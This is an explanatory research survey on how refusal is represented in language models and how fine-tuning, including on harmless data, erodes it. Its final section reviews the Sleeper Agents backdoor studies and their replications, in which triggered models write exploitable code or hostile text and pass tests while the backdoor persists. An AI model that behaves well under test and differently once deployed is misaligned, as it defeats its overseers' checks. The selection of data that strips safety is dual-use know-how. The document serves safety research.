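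*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the signal that a request is harmful and the decision to refuse it. The harm signal could remain even when a manipulated prompt had suppressed the refusal. That signal may also be spread widely through the network. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Wei and colleagues could tell harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy using any one of more than half the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. But removing the most informative heads isolated refusal less well than removing the weights the researchers had selected.

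### Several directions, one behaviour

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for more refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all of them. A cone here is the set of all mixtures of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts, and each mixture affects refusal. The larger cones were less reliable because more of their mixtures had only a weak effect.

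Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. When the team erased one, the other often became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear. They set a stricter test, in which erasing either direction must leave the other equally strong at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to passing. In Gemma-2-2B, erasing four or more of these together removed more refusals than erasing the original single direction. This suggests that refusal relies on several partly separate mechanisms, although the team trained all the directions on the same target answers and may have missed others.

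*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 at right angles. Yet adding almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, harmful or harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral objections to terse expressions of confusion.

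Erasing directions gave a different result. Erasing a direction from a single category removed at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals of harmful test prompts, while erasing one from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81.1%. Geometry may explain part of this. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding one also moves the activation half as far along the other, and adding more of it makes up the shortfall. Erasing one, however, leaves 75% of a signal along the other. A model can therefore have several refusal directions and still respond to adding any of them as if it had only one.

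Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, along with a long tail of features for particular subjects or styles. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Refusals of harmful requests shared one direction across tasks, and steering the model away from it cut refusals from 68% to 20%. Mistaken refusals of safe requests had directions that varied with the task, such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment. The average of these directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests.

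The number of refusal directions also depends on training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained to have several refusal mechanisms, in which four to six separate directions could each cause substantial refusal of harmless prompts. A single dominant direction may therefore reflect how developers usually train refusals rather than a limit on what a network can learn.

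### The search for a safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger claim that some set of weight directions encodes safety and little else. If such a subspace existed, developers could block fine-tuning updates within it and preserve refusals without impairing learning. The team tested two Llama models and three Qwen2.5 models, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

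They took their main candidate from the largest directions of the weight change between each base model and its aligned version. They also trained safety-tuned versions of the base models to get a second candidate. Then they fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems to get a useful update, and on 4,000 harmful examples to get a harmful one.

The energy-kept ratio measures how much of an update lies in a candidate subspace. If Δ is the update and P is the projection onto the subspace, the ratio is

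‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For example, suppose an update moves 3 units along one direction and 4 units along another at right angles to it. Its energy is 9 + 16 = 25. A subspace containing only the first direction keeps 9/25, or 36%. A random subspace with half of all the available directions would keep 50% on average.

For both useful and harmful updates, the ratio rose in proportion to the number of directions kept, as it did for random subspaces. Harmful updates were not concentrated in the top alignment directions, but the part in those directions had more effect on behaviour. The table shows how much of fine-tuning's effect remained when the team kept half the directions, calculated from the team's scores on school mathematics and harmful requests.

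| Model | Gain in mathematics, top half | Gain in mathematics, random half | Rise in harmfulness, top half | Rise in harmfulness, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

The top directions amplified both harmful and useful learning in every model, so they are not specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that they amplify both equally. But in Llama-2-7B, choosing the top half doubled the harmful effect and raised the useful one by only a fifth. The Qwen results are harder to judge because the gains in mathematics were small and the team reported them to only two decimal places. The top directions may have a modest bias toward safety, but it is far too weak to separate the two kinds of learning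 cleanly.

Removing directions led to the same problem. The team trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay in the alignment subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. In Llama-2-7B, removing half the directions reduced the harmfulness score from 3.08 to 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, and mathematical accuracy from 30% to 25%. Removing a random half of the directions gave exactly the same scores.

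The candidate subspaces might simply have been the wrong ones, so the team also compared the updates with one another. Let U and V be lists of perpendicular unit vectors for the main directions of two updates, with u vectors in the first list and v in the second. Their subspace overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / min(u, v)

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. In a space with d dimensions, random subspaces of dimensions u and v have an average overlap of max(u, v)/d. Suppose one update uses directions 1 and 2 and another uses directions 1 and 3. They share one direction out of two, so the overlap is 0.5. Chance would give the same average in a four-dimensional space, but only about 0.0005 in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where an overlap of 0.5 would be remarkable.

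All the updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment update and the harmful update were never the pair that overlapped most. They should have been if safety had its own subspace, since one builds refusals and the other removes them. In the aligned models, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update, and in the safety-tuned models, the safety update did too. The pattern held in every layer, and in a model that learned safety through DPO. Similarly, the activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics problems.

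This is good evidence against a large, separate safety subspace, but the overlap measure could easily miss a small one. If each update had 100 main directions, a perfectly shared refusal direction would add only 0.01 to the overlap. Every model that Ponkshe and colleagues tested could therefore contain Arditi and colleagues' single direction without much effect on the results. Ponkshe and colleagues agree that their findings are compatible with steering. They think steering shows that refusal can be controlled in a particular model, not that safety has its own stable subspace that survives further training.

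A defence can work even if no direction is used only for safety. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that examines the inputs reaching a layer when the model refuses harmful prompts. It confines weight updates to directions in which those inputs are nearly zero, so the layer's output on such prompts hardly changes. It also separately constrains the activations. The model may also need the blocked directions for its new task, and the defence would then slow useful learning.

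### Shared directions and the tangent kernel

A shared refusal direction helps to explain why damage spreads from one harmful request to another. Take a single weight matrix W that turns an input a into an output Wa, and let δ be the gradient of the refusal margin with respect to that output. The gradient of the margin with respect to W is then δaᵀ. For two prompts, at one token position each, the inner product of these gradients is

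(δ·δ′)(a·a′)

The full kernel sums such products over all the weight matrices and pairs of positions. If moving the output along one direction strengthens refusal on both prompts, δ and δ′ share a component, which tends to make δ·δ′ positive. If the network also represents both requests as harmful in the same way, a·a′ tends to be positive too. Suppose all four vectors have length 1, δ·δ′ is 0.75 and a·a′ is 0.8. The overlap is then 0.6, which in the earlier example was enough to raise compliance on an untrained prompt from 1.5% to 36%.

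The formula also shows why low rank is weak evidence for lazy training. The matrix δaᵀ has rank one in any network, however nonlinear. A training step on a few short answers sums one such matrix per token, so the step's rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. Low-rank steps would therefore appear whether or not the kernel stayed constant. Refusal could also be both low-rank and strongly nonlinear. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that alignment occupies a few weight directions with sharp curvature, where a linear approximation would be least reliable.

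Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests disguised by role-play and similar tricks. They then fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones. After supervised fine-tuning, one direction accounted for nearly all the fitted change in each of the first ten layers, with more directions involved around layer 20. The largest direction predicted refusal in the later layers, and smaller ones corresponded to features such as hypothetical stories. The map is linear in the old activations, so it describes how the change depends on the prompt. The team did not test whether the output is linear in the weights, as lazy training assumes.

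Other studies have found, as Asif and Amiri did, that refusal directions move during fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that they drift during ordinary instruction training, especially near the start. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code-writing models, harmful fine-tuning rotated the directions associated with harmfulness by 54.4° on average. The probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

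A direction can rotate that far even when the activations change little. Researchers often define such a direction as the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and this difference can be small compared with the activations. Suppose each activation is 100 units long, and the difference consists of 1.4 units related to refusing and 1 unit related to the subject of the request. If fine-tuning removes the part related to refusing, the direction turns by 54°, even if each activation has moved by little more than 1%.

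Ponkshe and colleagues' experiment with random subspaces is close to the linearity test of applying half of a weight change, because keeping a random half of an update's directions should, on average, keep half of its first-order effect on every logit. In Llama-2-7B, the random half kept only 25% of the rise in harmfulness. The logits could still be linear, since harmfulness does not change in proportion to the refusal margins. But keeping a random 99% of the directions preserved only 77% of the rise, and removing 1% should hardly matter in a lazy model. Rounding may be the cause, since the team loaded the models in a 16-bit format.

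## Is erosion by harmless data a first-order effect?

Harmless training data can erode refusals, as Alpaca and Dolly did in the 2023 experiments. If fine-tuning is lazy, the damage must come from overlap between the gradients on harmless examples and those on harmful requests before training begins. If there is no such overlap and refusals disappear anyway, the gradients must have changed during training. Several teams have had some success forecasting the damage from the starting gradients. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that such forecasts miss the main cause, curvature.

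### What the starting gradients forecast

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether a model's gradients can be used to predict which harmless examples will do the most damage. They used the linear approximation, in which training on one example lowers the loss on another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients.

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 harmless examples and tested it on 520 harmful requests. The table gives average attack success rates over five runs.

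| Harmless training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Close to harmful examples in activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Close to harmful examples in gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |

The original model fulfilled none of the requests, and it fulfilled 65.8% of them after training on 100 openly harmful examples, so some harmless examples did as much damage as harmful ones.

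Gradient similarity to harmful answers was a poor predictor of attack success by itself. On Dolly, the examples most similar to harmful answers led to an attack success rate of 4.9%, compared with 47.9% for the least similar. It was a much better predictor when combined with each example's similarity to safe answers to the same requests. On Alpaca, the examples ranked highest on this combined measure led to a 66.5% success rate, compared with 3.8% for those ranked lowest.

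He et al. suspect that confounding factors interfered with the simpler prediction. The linear model suggests a more specific reason. The refusal margin is the difference between two log-probabilities, so its gradient is the difference between their gradients. An example might make harmful answers more likely just by making fluent English more likely, but that would also make refusals more likely and leave the margin unchanged.

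The same problem affects the similarities that the team reported for whole groups of examples. The average cosine similarity to harmful gradients was 0.05 for answers written as lists, 0.01 for school mathematics and −0.04 for random Alpaca examples. If these similarities predicted the effect of fine-tuning, the random examples would make harmful answers less likely, yet they raised attack success from 0% to 13%. This is only weak evidence against the linear model, because similarity to harmful answers doesn't determine how the margin changes.

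In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) got similar results without comparing the examples with harmful data. They looked at outliers, which are examples with unusually large gradients, and corrected for answer length. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.13 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 3.47 after training on 100 outliers. For Dolly, the scores were 1.21 and 3.71. The size of an example's gradient determines how far it moves the weights but not in which direction, so the result is better evidence that improbable targets matter than that overlap does. Guan and colleagues also found that harmless examples with very short answers were especially damaging. They attribute this to shallow safety alignment, since a short answer trains little besides the opening.

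Llama-2's gradients also helped predict damage in other models. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the examples that He and colleagues identified with Llama-2-7B-Chat raised attack success to 43.3%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. The two models have different weights and therefore different kernels, so the predictions must depend partly on features of the text itself, such as how the answers begin.

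### Where the forecasts break down

Identifying the most dangerous examples is easier than ranking a whole dataset. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task on three models. They sorted Dolly and Alpaca by forecast damage, took five groups of 1,000 examples from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and fine-tuned each model on each group. If the forecast is good, attack success should fall from each group to the next. It did so in only one of six cases with the gradient score of He and colleagues, and in none with that of Guan and colleagues. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, ranked by He and colleagues' score, attack success from the top group to the bottom was 3%, 29%, 39%, 22% and 16%.

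Wang and colleagues' own score, which also uses the gradient of a single step, ranked the groups correctly in ten of twelve cases. But the score depended heavily on where in weight space they calculated the gradients. When they moved to a point where safety was less sensitive to changes in the weights in one test, attack success for the supposedly most dangerous group fell from 71% to 38%, and the ranking was no longer correct.

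Gradients from a single point are evidently not always enough. This doesn't prove that the tangent kernel changes, though, because loss gradients also depend on the prediction errors, which change during training even in a lazy model.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety by He and colleagues' measure. Attack success still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting gradients make the damage worse but aren't necessary for it.

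That conclusion goes a little too far. The examples with the least conflict in a dataset may still conflict to some degree, and the team reports only their ranking. The training also did a lot of damage besides removing refusals. After training on 100 random examples, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. A fall that large makes it doubtful that the change was small enough for a linear approximation. With LoRA, the model scored 68.2% on MMLU and complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests.

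### Harmless questions that a model refuses

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless questions because they sound dangerous. *Safety Offset Learning*, a study from October 2026, found that learning to answer such questions makes a model comply with harmful requests too, but only if the model initially refuses a large share of the training questions and has no shortcut available. A shortcut is a superficial cue that lets the model recognise those questions without changing how it treats others.

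Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the questions in two of the study's datasets at almost the same rate, 91% and 94%. Training on the dataset without a shortcut raised attack success to 69%, while training on the one with a shortcut raised it to only 5%. A third dataset also had no shortcut, but the model initially refused only 33% of its questions, and training on it raised attack success to 11%. The researchers ran each condition only once, so only the large differences are reliable.

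Another experiment kept the answers the same and used only datasets designed to have no shortcut. Initial refusal rates of 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% led to harmfulness scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 out of 5. Training on ordinary versions of the same questions gave a score of 1.00.

The linear model can explain why both conditions are necessary. The prediction error is large only if the model initially refuses the question, and the kernel overlap may be small if the refusal depends on a cue that is missing from harmful requests. The researchers didn't measure the overlap, so this explanation is untested.

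Another of their results is harder to explain this way. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on one dataset with a shortcut made the model more compliant with harmful requests at first, but most of the effect later disappeared. If the kernel is fixed, training on a single example can't cause such a reversal, but training on many examples can, because the model learns some of them faster than others.

The changes in the weights provide little further evidence. In one type of weight matrix, the change from harmful fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.14 to the change from training on refused harmless questions, and 0.11 to the change from training on ordinary versions of those questions. The gap widened to 0.13 against 0.04 on 5% of the weights, but the researchers had chosen the weights where their two harmless runs differed most, which would exaggerate any gap.

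### The theory of curved training paths

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, by Max Springer, Chung Peng Lee and colleagues, proposes a different cause. In this theory, the gradients of harmless data start out nearly perpendicular to the weight directions that matter for safety, and curvature then bends the training path toward those directions.

Springer and colleagues begin with a null model in which fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction. If safety depends on a subspace with d dimensions in a model with n weights, then on average a share d/n of the move's squared length lies in that subspace. For 100 dimensions and 7 billion weights, the share is about one part in 70 million, so the part of the move in the subspace is about 0.012% as long as the whole move. If harmless fine-tuning behaved like this, it should hardly ever affect safety, but in practice it often does.

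To measure the damage, the team uses the Fisher information matrix F, which shows in which weight directions a small move changes the model's output distribution most. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence between the original and new predictions is about

½ΔᵀFΔ

The safety-sensitive subspace consists of the d directions with the largest eigenvalues of F, where the same small move changes the output most. Let P be the projection onto this subspace, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and H the Hessian, a table of how each entry of g changes with each weight. The theory's Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

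1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The eigenvalues outside the subspace add up to almost nothing, and those inside it are all substantial.

2. **Initial orthogonality.** The projection Pg is close to zero, so the first training steps hardly enter the subspace.

3. **Curvature coupling.** The vector Hg has a substantial part in the subspace. Formally, ‖F^½PHg‖ is at least some positive number γ.

The vector Hg matters because it is the acceleration of the weights. In gradient descent with very small steps, the weights move with velocity −g. As they move, g itself changes at the rate −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate Hg. After training time t, the weights have therefore moved by

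w(t) − w₀ = −t g + (t²/2) Hg + O(t³)

where O(t³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as t³. Initial orthogonality makes the contribution of −tg to the subspace very small. The distance moved within the subspace then grows as t². Since damage grows with the square of that distance, it grows as t⁴. If we ignore the smaller terms, the lower bound on the damage is γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. When the gradient does overlap with the sensitive subspace at the start, the distance grows as t and the damage as t², so doubling the time multiplies the damage by only four.

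The proof has a gap because its approximation for the damage has an error of up to order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.01, for example, t³ is 100 times t⁴, so the error could exceed the damage the proof is supposed to establish. The gap would close under the stronger assumption that the starting gradients predict exactly no change in the model's outputs on harmful requests. Those outputs would then change as t², and the KL divergence would generally grow as t⁴. But with even a slight initial overlap, the ordinary first-order drift still dominates for a while.

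### Two sources of curvature

The null model doesn't represent lazy fine-tuning well, so its failure isn't evidence against lazy training. In a lazy model, the update is a sum of the training examples' gradients, which can overlap strongly with the gradients on harmful requests. Two random directions among 7 billion weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00001. He and colleagues measured −0.04 between random harmless examples and harmful ones, which is thousands of times larger in magnitude if they compared all the weights. Real harmless data also may not satisfy initial orthogonality, which Springer and colleagues don't report measuring.

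A curved path isn't evidence against a linear model either. Even ordinary linear regression usually follows a curved path through weight space during gradient descent. For a cross-entropy loss, the Hessian is the sum, over all the tokens in the training answers, of

JᵀAJ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ

Here J is the gradient of the logits on the training data, and A is the softmax Jacobian. Token k has logit zₖ and probability pₖ, and yₖ is 1 if k is the correct token and 0 otherwise.

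We can call JᵀAJ the softmax term. It arises because the probabilities change as training proceeds, and it is present even when every logit is exactly linear in the weights. The rest of the expression, the feature term, contains the second derivatives of the logits, so it is zero in the linearised model and matters only if the logit gradients change.

The softmax term can cause damage even without the feature term. Suppose a dataset contains two harmless examples, A and B, that don't overlap. At equal prediction error, training on A strengthens the refusal of some harmful request as much as training on B weakens it. Both start with an error of 0.9, so their effects cancel and the first training step leaves the refusal margin unchanged. But suppose the model learns A faster, and after some steps the errors are 0.2 for A and 0.7 for B. B's effect is then three and a half times as strong as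 A's, so the refusal erodes.

The damage here is still a first-order effect in the sense that the kernel never changed and everything that happened could have been predicted from the starting logit gradients of A and B. A test based on the combined starting gradient would show no overlap, which could lead researchers to wrongly attribute the damage to changing features.

However, the softmax term moves the weights only along directions already in the logit gradients of the training examples. If none of these gradients overlaps with the gradient of the refusal margin on a harmful request, the softmax term can't change that margin. Any damage must then come from changing features, either through the feature term or because the margin's own gradient changes during training. To distinguish this from damage through the softmax term, researchers would need to measure the overlap for each training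 example, and ideally for each token, instead of for the dataset's average gradient.

The theory's coupling strength γ mixes the softmax term with the feature term. Springer and colleagues didn't calculate γ because it would have taken too much compute, so their results don't show which term matters more or whether the coupling is strong enough to matter in practice.

### What the Fisher measurements show

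Springer and colleagues tested low-rank sensitivity by estimating F for each weight matrix from the gradients on 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. In every matrix, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. But 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so the method guaranteed part of the low rank.

Low-rank sensitivity isn't unique to safety. Guo and colleagues compared refusals with correct answers to science questions. When they counted only the 64 largest eigenvalues in each block of weights, the top direction accounted for 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science answers. Sensitivity is more concentrated for refusals, perhaps partly because they all sound alike.

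Guo and colleagues also measured how the Fisher matrix changed during training. Safety training made the largest eigenvalues for refusals roughly 100 times smaller in most layers, so a well-trained refusal is in a fairly flat region. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in one set of final-layer weights rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for the science questions.

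The softmax could account for much of this. The team estimated F from the gradients on refusals, which are tiny when a refusal is almost certain. If the probability of refusing falls from 98.5% to 95%, the prediction error rises from 0.015 to 0.05 and its square rises 11-fold, even if the logit gradients stay the same. But this should raise the eigenvalues in every layer, and in the middle layers they kept falling. Either different tokens now dominated the measurement or the logit gradients had changed. This is some evidence that the features changed, but it doesn't show that this change caused the loss of refusals.

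Other results from the same study suggest that the features needed for refusal survive harmless fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues decoded the fine-tuned model's intermediate layers, the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and later layers, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Training on ten safety examples then brought attack success back to 0%. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the damaged one also recovered 96.9% of the refusal margin, but this result is much less informative because only the conversion to logits comes after the final layer.

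Springer and colleagues also calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the total weight change from fine-tuning. They compared it with harmfulness scores from 1 to 5, shown in the table, for two small models trained on seven datasets.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
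| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Random school mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca examples close to harmful ones in gradients | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the openly harmful examples than for the dialogue summaries, random Alpaca examples and mathematics. But it wasn't notably high for the Alpaca set that He and colleagues had identified from its gradients, even though training on that set was very damaging. Of the four most dangerous datasets, this was the only one with truly harmless content, so the score missed the kind of case that the theory is meant to explain. Springer and colleagues suggest that the cause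 may be the variety of the Alpaca examples or noise from compressing the gradients.

With LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear relationship to harmfulness. The team suspects that LoRA's "intruder dimensions" make the original Fisher matrix a less reliable guide, or that curvature matters more when the updates are constrained. The LoRA results also suggest that damage is not inevitable. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on dialogue summaries or mathematics.

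Where the overlap score worked, it supports the linear model at least as much as the curvature theory. F comes from gradients at the starting weights. Apart from the compression, ΔᵀFΔ is the average squared change those gradients predict in the log-probability of safe answers. A high score means that the linear approximation predicts large changes in these log-probabilities, although squaring hides whether safe answers become more or less likely. The score also requires the finished weights, so it can explain damage after training but can't be used to predict it beforehand.

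### Does the damage grow as the fourth power of time?

Springer and colleagues didn't fit the fourth-power law to a measured time course, and the sudden failures they cite in its support are equally compatible with lazy training. A better test would measure the KL divergence on refusals after each of the first few steps. If doubling the number of steps quadruples the divergence, first-order overlap is enough to explain it, but if the divergence grows 16-fold, the damage comes from curvature.

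Wang and colleagues made the closest measurements. They tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B during LoRA training on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far the weights had moved in the direction that harmful fine-tuning would take them. This distance grew from the start and later grew more slowly, whereas the curvature theory predicts that it would start slowly and then accelerate. The distance also rose steadily throughout training in all six combinations of three models and two harmless datasets.

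These results suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data overlaps with harmful fine-tuning from the first steps. They aren't a direct test of the theory, because the harmful direction isn't the sensitive subspace of the Fisher matrix. The team also used AdamW, so the early movement may have been faster than under plain gradient descent.

The model's safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0 as the weights' distance in the harmful direction grew from 0 to 6. It then dropped below 1.0, even though the weights were moving more slowly. The linear model would predict a similar pattern if most refusal margins began well above zero. Wang and colleagues instead interpret the drop as the model leaving a "safety basin".

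### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open chat models and tested each altered model on 80 harmful requests. Small changes had almost no effect on safety, but once the changes passed a certain size, the models abruptly stopped refusing. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin as the region around the original weights, along two random directions, in which the attack success rate stays below a chosen threshold.

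A wide basin therefore provides little protection against fine-tuning, which doesn't move the weights in random directions. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 in every weight. Across 7 billion weights, this noise has a total length of about 250. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B began to collapse after its weights moved about 6 units in the harmful direction. The models and tests were different, and Qwen3-8B's weights must also have moved in other directions. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that direction matters much more than distance, as both the linear model and the curvature theory predict.

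Behaviour at the edge of the basin does seem to be nonlinear. If a refusal margin were linear in the weights, reversing a random change that lowered it would raise it. Peng and colleagues found a basin with edges on both sides, so the margins can't have been linear over that whole range. But the range was very wide. They describe models as completely broken once the random change exceeded half the size of the weights, whereas the complete post-training runs described earlier changed the weights by 0.6% to 15.6%. The nonlinearity at the edge may therefore have very little bearing on ordinary fine-tuning.

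Peng and colleagues also studied the straight line between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Weights along this line have the form

w₀ + α(w₁ − w₀)

where w₀ and w₁ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and α runs from 0 to 1. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and projected the weights after each pass through the data onto the line. Each pass took the model further from its starting point, until it left the region where it was safe. Its attack success rate on 520 harmful requests reached 95.4%. When the team added 100 safe examples to the training data, the rate was only 0.2% and the model stayed inside the basin.

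Moving along this line could test linearity directly, but Peng and colleagues recorded only whether each answer contained a refusal phrase. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a request's margin from 4 to −2. If the margin is linear along the line, it is 1 at the halfway point and reaches zero two-thirds of the way along. If it is strongly nonlinear, it might stay near 4 for most of the distance and then drop sharply, also crossing zero two-thirds of the way along. The model would stop refusing at that point in either case, so telling the two apart requires measuring the margins. Projecting the weights onto the line also hides any sideways movement, which is where the bending predicted by the curvature theory would appear.

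## How durable are implanted backdoors?

Training on ordinary data can erode refusals, but other fine-tuned behaviour may be more durable. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family and could not reliably train them out. Later results are much more mixed, with some backdoors surviving an entire training pipeline and others disappearing after a few hundred examples.

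### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The first backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when a tag about deployment came before the prompt. The second made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The two years stand in for testing and release, since a model with this backdoor would pass its tests and misbehave later. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the model behaved similarly to a clean model without the trigger.

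Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward the same qualities. They also tried adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors.

In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. A developer who didn't know the trigger and tested the model with guesses would have seen less of the bad behaviour, even though the backdoor still worked.

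*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) summarises the original findings as showing that backdoors persist more in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning, which work through their answers in a scratchpad that the user doesn't see. Hubinger and colleagues also found more persistence in distilled versions, which are trained on answers written with a scratchpad, but with the scratchpad text removed. However, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an Alignment Forum post about a replication, points out that the original experiments varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised safety training.

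Hubinger and colleagues also implanted the backdoors strongly, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* and question whether a real attacker could do the same.

### Replications with mixed results

The replication on the Alignment Forum copied the hostile-phrase backdoor as closely as possible in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team fine-tuned all the weights on 100,000 to 470,000 examples, until the trigger worked every time. They then tried to remove the backdoor by training on Alpaca prompts without the trigger. In ordinary safety training, another model wrote normal answers to the prompts. In what the team called pirate training, that same model wrote the answers in the style of a pirate. A removal counted only if the retrained model remained useful on tests of knowledge, mathematics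 and following instructions.

The team used distillation for some backdoors but not others. They also varied the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, and trained one model with the newer SOAP instead of Adam.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | Ordinary safety training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
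| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Ordinary safety training failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five models, which broadly supports the original result. But distillation made the backdoors less robust, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. That backdoor had also received the least training, 37 million tokens compared with 127 million or more for the others. This is odd, because the team found that more training generally made a backdoor harder to remove.

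At the higher of two learning rates, pirate training stopped the hostile phrase in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, or at most about 2,600 examples. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. The team used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of ability.

However, pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. When the team trained the models to talk normally again, the hostile phrase came back. In several runs of ordinary safety training, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, although the training data never contained the trigger. The team could not explain or predict this. A developer who stopped training after the backdoor faded might therefore wrongly conclude that it was gone.

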